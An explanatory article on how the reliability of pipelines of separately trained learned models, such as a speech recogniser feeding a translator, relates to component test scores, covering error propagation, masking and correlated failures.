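# Reliability of pipelines of separately trained learned components

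## What is a pipeline of separately trained models, and why are its parts trained apart?

A pipeline of separately trained models is an AI system in which several learned models run in a fixed order, each taking the outputs of earlier ones as input. A learned model is a program whose developers adjust a large set of numbers inside it (its parameters) until its outputs fit a body of training data, instead of writing rules for the task. In the pipeline, they train each model separately, without feedback from how the other models use its output. Many voice assistants, driving systems and chatbots that look things up before answering have this structure. Developers also tend to test the models one by one, and it is unclear how much they can learn about the whole system from those tests.

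### A recogniser and a translator

One example is a system that uses two models to turn spoken English into written German. A speech recogniser turns the recording into English text, and a translator turns that text into German. The translator's developers trained it on clean written English, with whole sentences and correct spelling and punctuation. They used none of this recogniser's transcripts, and the recogniser's developers used no German text.

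Each of the two models is a component. The interface is the point where the output of one becomes the input of the other, and the word also covers what may pass there: in this case a string of English words, and nothing of the speaker's tone of voice. The recogniser is upstream of the translator and the translator is downstream of the recogniser. (These are relative terms. Add a third model that reads the German aloud, and the translator is upstream of that one.)

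A component test evaluates one component alone, on inputs that the tester chose for it. For the recogniser, this usually means a set of recordings with known transcripts and a word error rate, which counts the wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken. For the translator, it means a set of written sentences and a measure of translation quality. The two tests need not have any sentences in common. An end-to-end test runs recordings through the whole pipeline and scores only the final German output, not the transcript in between.

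A group in Valencia entered a system very much like this in a 2026 competition for live speech translation. Iranzo-Sánchez, Mas-Mollà and colleagues (2026), in *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task*, describe how they put it together. For the recogniser they started from a public leaderboard and settled on Nvidia's Parakeet, which was small, handled several languages and already did well enough that they left its parameters alone. For the translator they dropped the previous year's model in favour of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, a general language model, partly because evaluations on text had shown such models well ahead of the older type. So component tests guided both choices. Then came the end-to-end test. With the previous year's recogniser still in place, and English scientific talks as input, the best version of the new translator scored 91.09 on an automatic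 measure of translation quality, against 86.85 for the old system. (The group also reworked the machinery around the translator, so the new model may not deserve all of the credit.)

Their account also shows how the translator depends on its input. In one example, the recogniser first transcribes "the weather in Palencia" as "the ether near Plasencia", then corrects it when more audio arrives. Even a perfect translation of the first guess would produce the wrong German. The form of the input matters too. Google's TranslateGemma scored almost the same as a Qwen model of equal size (89.45 against 89.48), but its developers had trained it with one fixed wording of the instructions, and it performed poorly when the group varied the wording or inserted extra context. The group chose Qwen partly for this reason.

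### The pipeline as a graph

With more than two models it helps to draw a picture. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, treat a system of learned models as a directed acyclic graph: one node for each model, an arrow from model v to model w wherever w takes v's output as input, and no path of arrows that leads back to where it started. The running example is about the smallest such graph there is:

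recording → recogniser → English text → translator → German text

If x is the recording, r the recogniser and t the translator, the system computes t(r(x)). In general, a model w may take some of the original input directly, together with the outputs of several other models. For example, a pedestrian detector may use the camera image and another model's distance estimates. If two models u and v feed w, its output is w(x_w, u(x_u), v(x_v)), where x_w, x_u and x_v are the parts of the original input that go directly to each model. Everything with a path of arrows to w, however long, is upstream of w.

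Wu and colleagues call training separate when the learning signal from a downstream model does not reach the models upstream of it. Developers can still train the downstream model on the upstream model's actual outputs, provided they train the upstream model first. In the running example, the developers did not train the translator on the recogniser's transcripts. If they later retrained it on those transcripts, errors included, the two models would still count as separately trained, because translation errors would still not be used to train the recogniser.

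### Reasons for training the parts separately

The alternative is end-to-end training, in which developers train all the parts together on the error of the final output. Wu and colleagues, mostly at Facebook's AI research laboratory, list reasons why this is often infeasible in large systems.

The first reason the parts are trained apart is ownership. Some of the models may belong to a cloud provider, and the customer cannot change them. Even where the parameters are public, many teams use a model unchanged. The Valencia group used a recogniser from one company and a translator from another, and neither company trained its model to work with the other's. In *Software Dependencies 2.0*, Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) examined 401 open-source projects that build on models from public collections, and found more than one such model in 52.6% of them. That figure overstates how common pipelines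 are, since many of the models were interchangeable alternatives for the same job. But in half of the projects, a reused model interacted with another model, for instance by passing features to it or refining its output.

Models also change at different speeds. A company may update a model of its users' tastes every few hours, but nobody retrains a large language model that often. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) compared successive releases of 323 open-source projects. The projects changed which outside models they used in 406 of 2,814 steps from one release to the next, about a third as often as they changed ordinary software libraries. Developers mostly added models and seldom replaced old ones, so a pipeline can easily contain parts of quite different ages.

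Some parts are trained separately because gradient training cannot reach them. This standard method for training neural networks calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would change the final error, then adjusts all the parameters to reduce that error. It works across a chain only if the error varies smoothly with everything in between. Decision trees, which companies commonly use to select features, don't meet this requirement. Neither does plain text at an interface, because a tiny change in the recogniser's parameters usually leaves the transcript unchanged and occasionally swaps one word for another, so there is no gradient to follow. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) treats this as the normal condition of systems made of several interacting components, and surveys other methods for tuning them. Sometimes the obstacle is more practical, such as two models written in incompatible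 software frameworks.

The available data can also be a reason to train the parts separately. Wu and colleagues mention training data stored in different data centres. In speech translation, recordings paired with translations are scarce, but developers can train a recogniser and a translator on large existing collections, as Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues (2025) explain in *Hearing to Translate*.

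Wu and colleagues also point out that one upstream model may serve hundreds or thousands of downstream ones. Suppose the recogniser feeds a translator, a subtitling tool and a search index. In joint training, each would pull the recogniser's parameters in a somewhat different direction, and somebody would have to decide how much weight to give each one.

Wu and colleagues do not measure how often each of these reasons applies, and some pipelines exist simply because their builders preferred them. In *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) argue that people have to break big problems into small ones to think about them, whereas learning algorithms have no such limit. They think people split up learned systems anyway mainly to build in what they already know about the structure of the task and to reuse models. In an image-captioning competition, some entrants used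 a chain of models and others trained a single one.

### Pipelines in current use

The most elaborate pipelines are probably those for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents and a language model writes an answer from the results. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) counts eight stages in a modern version, including a model that turns text into vectors for the search, a reranker that sorts the results by relevance, and a step that shortens the chosen passages before the language model receives them. Several of the stages, though not necessarily all, are usually learned models. Researchers typically evaluate a new technique for one stage in isolation.

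Driving software is the classic case. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, describe the state of the art as predominantly modular, with a chain from sensing through perception and planning to control, and more and more learned models inside the modules. The typical design in the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) has eight separate vision components in the perception part alone. Mobileye, which supplies such systems to carmakers, writes in *Compound AI* (2025) that it develops perception, planning and actuation independently. However, a system can have distinct components that are trained together. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company's model has distinct components and produces readable intermediate results such as objects and road layout, but the learning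 signal runs through the whole model during training. The industry is moving toward end-to-end models, as *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) recounts, even though the modular design is easier to debug and lets engineers replace one component at a time.

Chains built around language models are common outside search, too. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* recommends three designs, one of which chains a speech recogniser, a language model and a speech generator. OpenAI suggests this design to developers who want to inspect the text between stages or "replace each component independently". The other two designs give up some of that control for a more fluid conversation.

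### Why "correct" composes and "95% accurate" does not

Programmers have built large systems out of small, separately tested parts for decades, and this mostly works. Kästner and colleagues attribute the difference between those systems and pipelines of learned models to the specification, a statement of what a part should do that determines, for any given input, whether an output is correct.

Their example of ordinary software is a program that computes taxes. One part works out the income, a second works out the deductions, and a third writes the tax return. Each output is right or wrong, and nobody would accept a program that gets 98% of tax returns right. If every part gives the correct output for any valid input, the return is correct. If the return is wrong, an engineer can check each part against its own input, and will not blame the deductions part for a wrong income figure from upstream.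 Repairing a part can never make the program less correct; at worst, it exposes another existing bug.

A learned component offers nothing like this. Developers use machine learning because they cannot write down what makes a translation or a caption correct, and competent judges will disagree about particular cases. Even where right and wrong are clear, everyone expects some wrong outputs. The developers have only an average, such as acceptable outputs on 95% of a sample they hope is representative. The National Academies describe the set of training examples as the component's specification, and say it is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible input.

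If the recogniser and the translator are each correct on every valid input, the pipeline is correct too, because the translator can handle any English text the recogniser passes on. Average accuracies don't combine this way, because each describes performance on one collection of inputs. Suppose the recogniser transcribes 95% of recordings properly and the translator gets 95% of clean written sentences right. The translator's figure doesn't cover garbled transcripts, because the test contained none. It may not even hold for the good transcripts, since people speak differently from how they write, and the sentences that are easy to recognise may not be the ones that are easy to translate.

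Ullrich and colleagues report that engineers of modular driving software can establish the safety of each service separately, then update one service without re-examining the entire system, provided each service performs to its specification. That condition is difficult to meet for a learned service.

Kästner and colleagues withdraw much of this contrast in the second half of their essay. Ordinary software rarely has the strict specifications described in textbooks. Most specifications are informal, cover only part of the behaviour, or are never written down. Parts that work well alone can also interfere with each other when combined, which software engineers call feature interaction. The standard example is a telephone system in which call forwarding and call waiting, developed separately, both act on the same call when the line is busy.

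A closer parallel to a pipeline is their case of two plugins for the blogging software WordPress. One replaces "[:weather:]" with a weather report, and the other turns ":]" into a smiley. Each works on its own, but if the smiley plugin runs first, it replaces the end of the weather code, and the weather plugin receives altered text that it no longer recognises. Better specifications would not obviously help. If both plugins required the original text, nobody could use them together, and if each had to allow for any alteration, its author could guarantee nothing about the result.

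They conclude that learned components worsen an old problem rather than create a new one. Engineers have long known that testing each part separately is not enough, so they also test the assembled system, limit how the parts can affect one another, and decide in advance how to settle conflicts. For example, a car that gets several suggested speeds from different components can always take the lowest. Teams that run AI agents seem to take a similar approach. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), based on 20 interviews and a survey of 306 practitioners, found that they get reliability more from system design than from better algorithms.

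The reply is fair, but the two cases still differ. When the two plugins clash, a programmer can see that the result is wrong, say exactly why, and fix it permanently by changing the order. When the translator mangles one sentence in twenty, there is no such bug to find, because the component is performing at its stated accuracy.

The essay argues from examples, and newer experiments measure the gap between parts and whole. Levy and colleagues combined the three changes that had improved retrieval most when tested one at a time. Their separate gains in the quality of the search results added up to 46.6%, but a pipeline with all three gained 17.2%. On a different measure, whether the answers were faithful to the documents, the combined gain was roughly the sum of the separate ones. Chen, Hou and Rui (2026), in *When Rerankers Work Together*, placed a new reranker before an existing one and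 raised the share of correct answers from 21.49% to 28.51%. The new reranker alone reached 31.49%, so the pipeline would have done better without the old one.

Tests of the parts are therefore sometimes a decent guide to a pipeline's reliability, but they can also be badly misleading. A pipeline's reliability is the probability that it gives an acceptable output on the inputs it meets in actual use. If we only have a score for each component, on inputs chosen for that component, what can we infer about the reliability of the whole?

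## How do the errors of the parts combine into errors of the whole?

It is easiest to start with failures of the yes-or-no kind, where every output is either acceptable or not. Take the speech translator again, with a third model that reads the German aloud. For a given recording, let S1 mean that the recogniser produces a correct transcript, S2 that the translator would turn a correct transcript into good German, and S3 that the speech generator would read good German properly. The probability that all three succeed is

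P(S1 and S2 and S3) = P(S1) × P(S2 | S1) × P(S3 | S1 and S2)

where the upright bar means "given". This is the chain rule of probability, and it is exact for any pipeline. P(S2 | S1) is the translator's success rate on only those recordings that the recogniser got right.

Component tests don't measure these conditional probabilities. The usual shortcut is the product rule, which multiplies the scores from the separate tests. If the recogniser scores 0.95 and the other two score 0.90 each, the product is 0.77. Engineers use the same rule for machines whose parts must all work, provided the parts fail independently.

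The shortcut uses the translator's score in isolation in place of P(S2 | S1), the translator's success rate when the recogniser is right. The two can differ even if the test sentences are exactly what people say to the system. Suppose that, out of 1,000 recordings, the recogniser transcribes 950 correctly, and the translator would get 900 right if it had perfect transcripts of them all. If the 50 recordings the recogniser gets wrong are full of dialect that the translator would also get wrong, the translator succeeds on 900 of the 950 good transcripts, or 94.7%, and the two models together get 900 recordings right. If instead no recording is hard for both, the translator succeeds on 850 of the 950, and together they get 850 right. The product rule gives 855 in both cases because the component scores are the same.

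### Limits that hold without independence

Counting recordings also shows how far off the product rule can be. With all three models, the numbers of failures are 50, 100 and 100. If no two models fail on the same recording, they spoil 250 and the pipeline succeeds on 750. If the failures overlap as much as possible, they spoil only 100 and it succeeds on 900. So reliability lies between 0.75 and 0.90, however the failures overlap. For success rates p_1 to p_n, the general form is

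1 − [(1 − p_1) + … + (1 − p_n)] ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ the smallest p_i

with zero as the lower limit if the left side is negative. The idea goes back to George Boole's work on logic in the 1850s. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, a paper on building reliable problem-solvers out of unreliable ones, calls it the serial law. The proof is short. The share of cases with at least one failure cannot exceed the sum of the separate failure rates, and all the stages cannot succeed together more often than any one of them succeeds. Aksu concludes that reliability falls geometrically as a chain gets longer, but that part needs independence.

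In the example, the product, 0.77, is close to the bottom of the range. When failures are rare, chance overlaps between them are much rarer still, so independent failures lower the pipeline's reliability nearly as much as failures that never coincide. For a short chain of good components, the product rule can therefore overestimate reliability only slightly (here by two percentage points) but can underestimate it by much more (here by thirteen).

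Component scores are less informative about long chains than about short ones. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, consider ten components that are each right 90% of the time. The whole is right 90% of the time if the components all fail on the same tenth of the cases, and never right if each fails on a different tenth. The product rule, which assumes independent failures, gives 35%. Without some measurement of how the failures overlap, the component scores barely narrow down the accuracy of such a chain.

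Even for short chains, the limits hold only if all the rates refer to the same cases. The translator's 90% therefore has to be its success rate on correct transcripts of the recordings users make. Developers can measure this by having people transcribe a sample of these recordings and running the translator on the transcripts, but that takes more work than quoting a published benchmark.

### When a later stage masks an error

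We have assumed so far that any error at any stage spoils the result. Aksu states this as an explicit condition of the serial law, but it is false for many pipelines. If the recogniser writes "their" for "there" or drops a comma, the transcript is wrong by a strict test, but a decent translator will often produce the same German. Masking occurs when a later component gives an acceptable output despite an upstream error.

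Masking adds a second term to the sum. For the recogniser and translator alone,

P(good German) = P(S1) × P(good German | S1) + P(not S1) × P(good German | not S1)

Suppose the recogniser gets 80% of transcripts exactly right, and the translator produces good German from 90% of the correct transcripts and 60% of the flawed ones. The pipeline then succeeds on 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.84 of recordings. If the translator never masked the recogniser's errors, it would succeed on only 0.72. Because 0.84 is higher than the recogniser's own 0.80, the success rate of the weakest stage is no longer an upper limit. The lower limit still holds, since masking can only add successes.

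Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, model the perception software of driverless cars. They distinguish primary errors, which a component makes by itself, from propagated errors, which a bad input triggers, and stress that an upstream error makes a downstream one more likely but not certain. This matters more in longer chains. Suppose each stage fails on 5% of good inputs and half of bad ones. If f is the failure rate after one stage, the rate after the next is 0.05 × (1 − f) + 0.5 × f, which levels off at about 9% within ten stages. If every bad input led to a bad output, the rate after ten stages would be 40%.

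The apparent rate of masking varied by task when Shin and colleagues had language models solve problems piece by piece and checked the pieces against reference answers. (The pieces came from repeated calls to one model, not from separately trained models.) When the pieces were text-processing commands, string operations or Python functions, at most 1.6% of the combined results were right despite a wrong piece. For questions that need several facts in a row, such as the year in which the issuer of a certain proclamation died, the figure ranged from 6.8% to 36.8%. Some of these cases only looked like masking, because a step was marked wrong if its wording differed from the reference. In the group with the highest figure, 39.2% of the final answers were wrong under this strict scoring, but only 29.5% were wrong once the scorers accepted alternative names, so at least a quarter of the apparent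 masking in that group came from the scoring.

Some of the rest probably comes from what the later steps had in front of them. In the fact questions, the model could consult the source passages at every step, so a wrong intermediate answer did not have to be fatal. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, tested this directly. They built a four-stage chain for mathematical word problems, with the same language model at every stage, and planted a false calculation and a wrong answer in the output of the first stage. When each later stage received only its predecessor's output, the chain kept between 23% and 37% of its fault-free accuracy on three of the four models they tried. When the later stages also received the original problem, it kept about 70%. Most of the gain came from giving the problem to the very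 next stage, and it largely disappeared when the experimenters blanked out the problem's words. (The fourth model solved so few problems in this chain, 20%, that the planted fault made no detectable difference.)

A translator that receives only text is restricted in the same way as those stages. It can use context to identify a word as probably wrong, but it can't check the recording.

*VākQA* (2026), a benchmark of spoken questions in Telugu, compares a language model's answers from a real speech recogniser's transcripts with its answers from correct ones. The word error rate was about 30%, so most of the recogniser's transcripts presumably contained a mistake. Yet they led to worse answers for only 11.9% of the questions and better answers for 4.8%, and the rest scored the same. This suggests that the language model masked many of the recogniser's errors, although the unchanged group must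 include questions that the model would have answered badly anyway. Errors that were not masked could make an answer completely wrong. For example, the recogniser misheard the word for ringworm as a similar-sounding one, and the model answered "heat" instead of "fungus".

### Errors of degree

Many components put out quantities, such as the distance to a pedestrian, and it makes little sense to call a distance simply right or wrong. Let E_i be the total error after stage i, meaning the gap between its actual output and the output of a chain in which every stage up to that point was perfect. Two things contribute to it:

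- Stage i adds an error of its own. Call this e_i, the gap between its output and the ideal output for the input it actually received.
- The input was already off by E_(i−1). Even a perfect stage would pass this on, possibly enlarged. Let L be the most by which the true mapping from input to output can magnify a difference between two inputs.

The total cannot exceed the sum of the two, so

E_i ≤ e_i + L × E_(i−1)

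A later stage can magnify an earlier stage's error. If one model estimates the direction of a pedestrian 30 metres away and another converts that direction into a position, an error of a hundredth of a radian in the direction becomes an error of about 30 centimetres in the position. A later stage can also shrink an error. If it averages two readings and only one is off, the average is off by half as much.

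If four stages each add an error of 0.01 and L = 3, the upper bound on the total error grows from 0.01 to 0.04, then 0.13, then 0.40. The first stage's error, tripled three times, accounts for 0.27 of that, and the last stage's for only 0.01. With L = 0.5, the bounds are 0.01, 0.015, 0.0175 and about 0.019, and they never pass 0.02 even with more stages. Earlier errors shrink at each later stage, so the last stage's error contributes the most. With L = 1, the errors add up. *Neuro Symbolic Knowledge Reasoning for Procedural Video Question Answering* (2025) describes all three cases, with L above, below and equal to 1.

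Real stages differ in how much they magnify errors. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) gives a general limit on the total error, which is the sum of each stage's own error multiplied by the magnification factor L of every later stage. The paper uses this limit to explain why models that look almost perfect on single steps deteriorate over long sequences. Most component tests would miss an error of 0.0001 per stage, but if L is 1.5 at every stage, the limit on the total is about 0.66 after twenty stages.

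A component test doesn't quite measure e_i, because the tester supplies correct inputs and the pipeline supplies slightly wrong ones. The recursion still holds if we define e_i as the error on correct inputs, provided that L then describes the learned model instead of the true mapping. This can be a poor choice, because a learned model's output may change sharply in response to small input changes that shouldn't matter.

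Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification*, tried this second version on small language models that carried out graph algorithms step by step. Each model read its own earlier steps, so again this was not a chain of separate models. The extra error from building on those steps grew over six steps, and so did the calculated limit. But the limit overestimated the size of the error, by a factor of about 8 for a Qwen model and between 100,000 and a million for the Llama and Gemma models. They also found the fading case, in which more steps meant less error, in small networks trained to imitate a procedure that moves closer to the right answer with each step.

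Such limits run high partly because they assume that errors at different stages always add up, though an overestimate at one stage can cancel an underestimate at another. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs*, construct a small example in which the direction of the errors matters more than their size. Three steps estimate three numbers, whose true values are 0.5, −1 and 0.5, and the chain computes the first minus twice the second plus the third. The right result is 3. If the three estimates have independent errors with an average square of 1, the final squared error averages 1 + 4 + 1 = 6. Now replace all three estimates with their common average. The average squared error per step falls to 5/6, so this system would score better on average component error. But its final result is always 0, because the three equal numbers cancel, and its final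 squared error is 9.

### Which description suits which pipeline

The recursion for graded errors is useful when components pass numbers to each other and a small change upstream causes a small change downstream. This is often true of positions, speeds and distances, but usually not of text. Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades*, studied a recogniser that passes spoken Korean questions to a language model, and found that one wrong character can change which question the speaker seems to be asking. The error is tiny when measured in characters, but it makes the answer useless. The Valencia group's recogniser produced a similar error, "Plasencia" for "Palencia". A missing comma is just as small an error and usually harmless, so no sensible value of L covers both cases. The chain rule with a term for masking is therefore a better description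 of the recogniser and translator, and of most pipelines that pass labels, documents or program code.

An analysis of driving software has to cover both yes-or-no failures and numerical errors. A detector can miss a pedestrian altogether, or it can place one 40 centimetres from the true position. A numerical error can cause a yes-or-no failure when the software has to make a decision. Suppose the car is meant to brake for anyone within 20 metres, and its distance estimate is off by at most 0.4 metres. For a pedestrian at 15 metres, the error has no effect on whether the car brakes. For one at 19.8 metres, the car might not brake because of the error.

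## Do separately trained components fail independently?

Multiplying component scores gives the right answer only if the components fail independently, meaning that one component's failure does not change the probability that another fails. Training them separately does not ensure this, because they may still fail on the same inputs.

*Estimating Performance of Pipelined Spoken Language Translation Systems* describes an early measurement on a speech translator much like the running example. The researchers took 1,001 spoken queries from an American evaluation of December 1993 and tested four stages of the system. When one stage failed, they gave the next stage a corrected input, to find out whether it would have failed anyway. The recogniser got 789 queries right, and the stage that analysed their grammar and meaning failed on 83 of those, or 10.5%. Of the 212 queries that the recogniser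 got wrong, the analysis stage failed on 77, or 36%, even though it now had the correct words. The product of the four success rates implies that the system would fail on 53.5% of the queries. It actually failed on 46.2%, because many of the failures fell on the same queries. (Parts of this system used hand-written grammar rules, so it was not purely a chain of learned models.)

### Why models trained apart fail together

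Some inputs, such as a rambling sentence full of false starts, are hard for every component. But if the recogniser does worst on very short phrases and the translator does worst on very long ones, their failures will coincide less often than if they were independent.

But difficulty may not explain most of the overlap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models on judging how two sentences relate, using 1,000 items that 100 people had also labelled. All nine models disagreed with the human majority on 51 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect less than one such item. A majority vote of the nine was 22 percentage points less accurate than a vote of independent judges would have been, and item difficulty explained only 6.8% of that gap. However, Kohli measured difficulty by how much the human labellers disagreed, and an item that is easy for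 people can still be hard for every model.

Shared training data can also cause components to fail together. In *Harnessing Disagreement*, McDonnell, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained two very different classifiers on the same network traffic records to rate the severity of possible attacks. One was a random forest, which combines the votes of 500 decision trees. The other was a nearest-neighbour method, which uses the labels of the five most similar training records. On 82,332 new records, the forest was wrong 19.3% of the time and the nearest-neighbour method 19.7%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 3.8% of the records, but both were wrong on 13.4%, or 3.53 times as many. McDonnell and colleagues attribute this to the shared training data and the 30 input features both methods used.

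They repeated the test on hospital records, predicting whether a patient would be readmitted, and the ratio was only 1.30. The two ratios are not directly comparable because the forest was wrong on about half of the hospital cases, and at that error rate joint errors cannot reach twice the independent rate. But the correlation between the errors was also lower, at 0.28 compared with 0.61, so the dependence was weaker.

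Components may also be built from the same model. Developers often adapt a large general model, known as a base model or foundation model, to their task, so a translator and a summariser from different companies can share most of their parameters. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) tested whether this kind of sharing leads systems to fail the same people. To the researchers' surprise, it did not always do so. The method of adaptation made a large difference, with outcomes consistently more alike when the researchers trained only a simple layer on top of an unchanged base model than when they retrained the base model itself.

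In principle, developers can often build two equally accurate models that make different mistakes. But according to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), standard training often fails to produce such pairs unless developers aim for them.

### Dependence helps a chain and hurts a backup

Suppose two components have failure rates q_1 and q_2, and let c be the amount by which their rate of joint failure exceeds the product of the two. Then

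P(both fail) = q_1 × q_2 + c

P(both succeed) = (1 − q_1) × (1 − q_2) + c

The same c appears in both lines because each component has a fixed number of failures to distribute. Whenever one more failure of the first component falls on a case that the second also gets wrong, one more case is left with no failure at all. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write c in terms of the correlation ρ, which is 0 for independent failures and 1 for components that fail on exactly the same cases:

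c = ρ × √(q_1 × (1 − q_1) × q_2 × (1 − q_2))

A chain without masking needs both components to succeed, so a positive c makes it more reliable than the product rule predicts. If the second component is instead a backup that does the same job and takes over when the first one fails, the system fails only if both do, so a positive c makes it less reliable than the rule predicts.

If two components each fail on 10% of cases and their failures are independent, a chain of the two fails on 19% of cases, and a system that uses one as a backup for the other fails on 1%. If their failures have a correlation of 0.5, the covariance c is 0.045, so the chain fails on 14.5% of cases and the system with a backup on 5.5%. Assuming independence would therefore slightly overstate the chain's failure rate but understate the backed-up system's by a factor of more than five.

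### An experiment with shared and different models

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, varied how much two components had in common and counted their joint failures. They ran 18,000 missions, small retail and financial tasks such as adding up an order, applying a refund policy or checking a transaction against a limit. In each mission, one language model did its part and handed over to a second. Each model had a contract, a list of rules that its output had to satisfy. Ordinary program code checked the rules, so the joint failures could not come from the blind spots of a language model judge. They fixed their hypotheses and sample sizes before collecting the results.

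The model that went first was always Mistral Small, which has 24 billion parameters. They tried three models in second place, for 6,000 missions each:

| Second model | First fails | Second fails | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, observed | Share of missions with any failure in which both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy of Mistral Small | 39.4% | 37.2% | 14.6% | 36.3% | 90.0% |
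| Ministral 8B (same company) | 39.3% | 50.8% | 19.9% | 38.2% | 73.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B (another company) | 37.9% | 36.9% | 14.0% | 33.1% | 79.4% |

At least one of two copies of Mistral Small broke its contract in 2,418 missions, and both did in 2,177 of those, so a second copy would have been almost useless as a backup. As a chain, however, the pair did far better than the product rule predicts, with both copies complying in 59.7% of missions rather than 38.1%.

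The results with Ministral and Gemma matter more here because two copies of one model are not separately trained components. These models still failed together with Mistral Small about twice as often as independent models would.

The last column of the table favours Ministral, from the same company, over Gemma, from another company, because Ministral was a weaker model. It failed alone in 757 missions, which lowers the percentage in that column without making the two models' failures any less linked. The odds ratio avoids this problem by dividing the odds that the second model fails when the first has failed by the odds that it fails when the first has complied. It was about 784 for the two copies, 131 with Ministral and 107 with Gemma. The drop from 784 is statistically clear, but the difference between 131 and 107 could easily be chance. Using a different model therefore weakened the dependence,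 but choosing one from another company made no reliable further difference. Bhardwaj and colleagues disclose that they chose this statistic after seeing the data. The test they had fixed in advance also found less dependence with Gemma than with a second copy.

The second model read the first one's output, so some errors may have passed from one to the other. In smaller experiments, the models worked on the same mission in parallel without seeing each other's output. Two copies of the same model again failed together more than two different models did. The weakest association in any of these experiments, between models from different companies, still had an odds ratio of about 18.5.

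The experiment included only one substitute from the same company as Mistral Small and one from another company, and a substitute can differ from Mistral Small in ability as well as origin. The results therefore cannot show whether buying models from several companies helps in general. The outcome is also narrower than reliability in the usual sense, since a model can follow every rule in its contract and still produce poor results.

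### A lower limit that assumes nothing about dependence

The limits that hold for any kind of dependence are often too wide to be useful, so Bhardwaj and colleagues narrow the range by measuring part of the dependence. The result is what they call a certificate: a floor that the reliability of the whole reaches or exceeds, with 95% confidence. For four components, the steps are:

1. Run the components on the same missions and record which of them comply in each.
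2. Calculate how often each component complies (four rates) and how often each pair complies together (six rates).
3. Put confidence limits around the ten rates, wide enough that all ten true values lie inside their limits at once with a probability of at least 95%.
4. Find the worst case that fits. There are 16 possible patterns of success and failure, each with an unknown probability, and every measured rate is the sum of some of these probabilities. Linear programming is a standard method for making one such sum as small as possible while others stay within given limits. Here it finds the lowest probability of all four complying together, and that is the certified floor.

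If the confidence limits are all correct, the true probabilities are among the combinations that the method searches, so the worst combination is at least as bad as the true one.

Suppose three components each succeed on exactly 60% of cases, and any two succeed together on exactly 46.5%. Then the first succeeds while the second fails on 13.5% of cases, and the first succeeds while the third fails on also 13.5%. All three succeed on between 60 − 13.5 − 13.5 = 33% of cases, if these two sets of cases don't overlap, and 46.5%, if they are identical. The product rule gives 21.6%, which is below this range.

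Bhardwaj and colleagues applied the method to a separate set of 717 missions with four copies of Mistral Small. All four copies complied in 53.3% of the missions. The ten compliance rates for single components and pairs gave a certified lower bound of 24.55% on this figure, and adding the four rates for groups of three raised the bound to 41.16%. Most of the remaining gap comes from the small sample, since the fourteen rates would place the rate for all four between 52.7% and 53.4% if they were exact.

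A team that can run the whole pipeline doesn't need this method, because it can count the successes directly. For these 717 missions, an ordinary confidence limit based on that count would be about 0.50. The certificate is useful when a team can test the components together only in smaller groups. It holds only as long as the models, their arrangement and the mix of missions stay the same as in the test. The number of patterns also doubles with each added component, which rules out very long chains.

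### When a model of the dependence is wrong

Reliability can also be calculated from a statistical model of the dependence, but the result may be wrong even if the model perfectly fits unlimited data on single components and pairs. A common choice, the one-factor Gaussian copula, assumes that a single hidden quantity, such as the difficulty of the case, makes all the components more or less likely to fail. In the three-component example, this model gives a 39.2% probability that all three succeed, but a true value of 33.0% would fit the same measurements exactly.

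If the truth is 33.0%, more data makes the model's lower confidence limit less likely to fall below it, as it should. The limit is the model's estimate minus an allowance for sampling error. In a small sample the allowance is large, and the limit sometimes falls below 33.0% by luck. As the sample grows, the allowance shrinks, but the estimate stays near 39.2%. Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated this with a limit that should be below the truth in 95% of runs. It was below the truth in 36% of runs with 250 cases and in 1% of runs with 2,000. When the simulated failures followed the assumed model, the limit was below the truth in 94% to 96% of runs. The certified floor never exceeded the truth in either kind of run.

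Real models can depart from this assumption as well. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 language models. All of them failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%, while a one-factor model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted 2.1%. Chen's explanation is that a few problems defeat every model. If these make up a share s of all cases, and each of m models fails independently on the rest with probability a, then

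P(all fail) = s + (1 − s) × a^m

If all models fail on 5% of cases (s) and each fails independently on 10% of the rest (a), one model fails on 14.5% of cases, two fail together on 6.0%, and three on 5.1%. Adding more models as backups can't bring the joint failure rate below 5%. Seventeen problems is a small sample, and a few errors in the answer key would produce the same pattern.

### Choosing a backup

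Using models from different companies is only a weak guarantee that they will fail independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some wrong options are tempting to anyone, so shared training data or design need not explain all of the excess. Two models from the same company matched about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. Accuracy mattered more, with matches rising by about 5 points for each standard deviation increase in one model's accuracy.

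Upgrading a component may therefore make its errors more correlated with those of its backup. When McDonnell and colleagues enlarged their random forest, its accuracy rose by half a percentage point, and the correlation between its errors and the other classifier's rose slightly, from 0.58 to 0.61.

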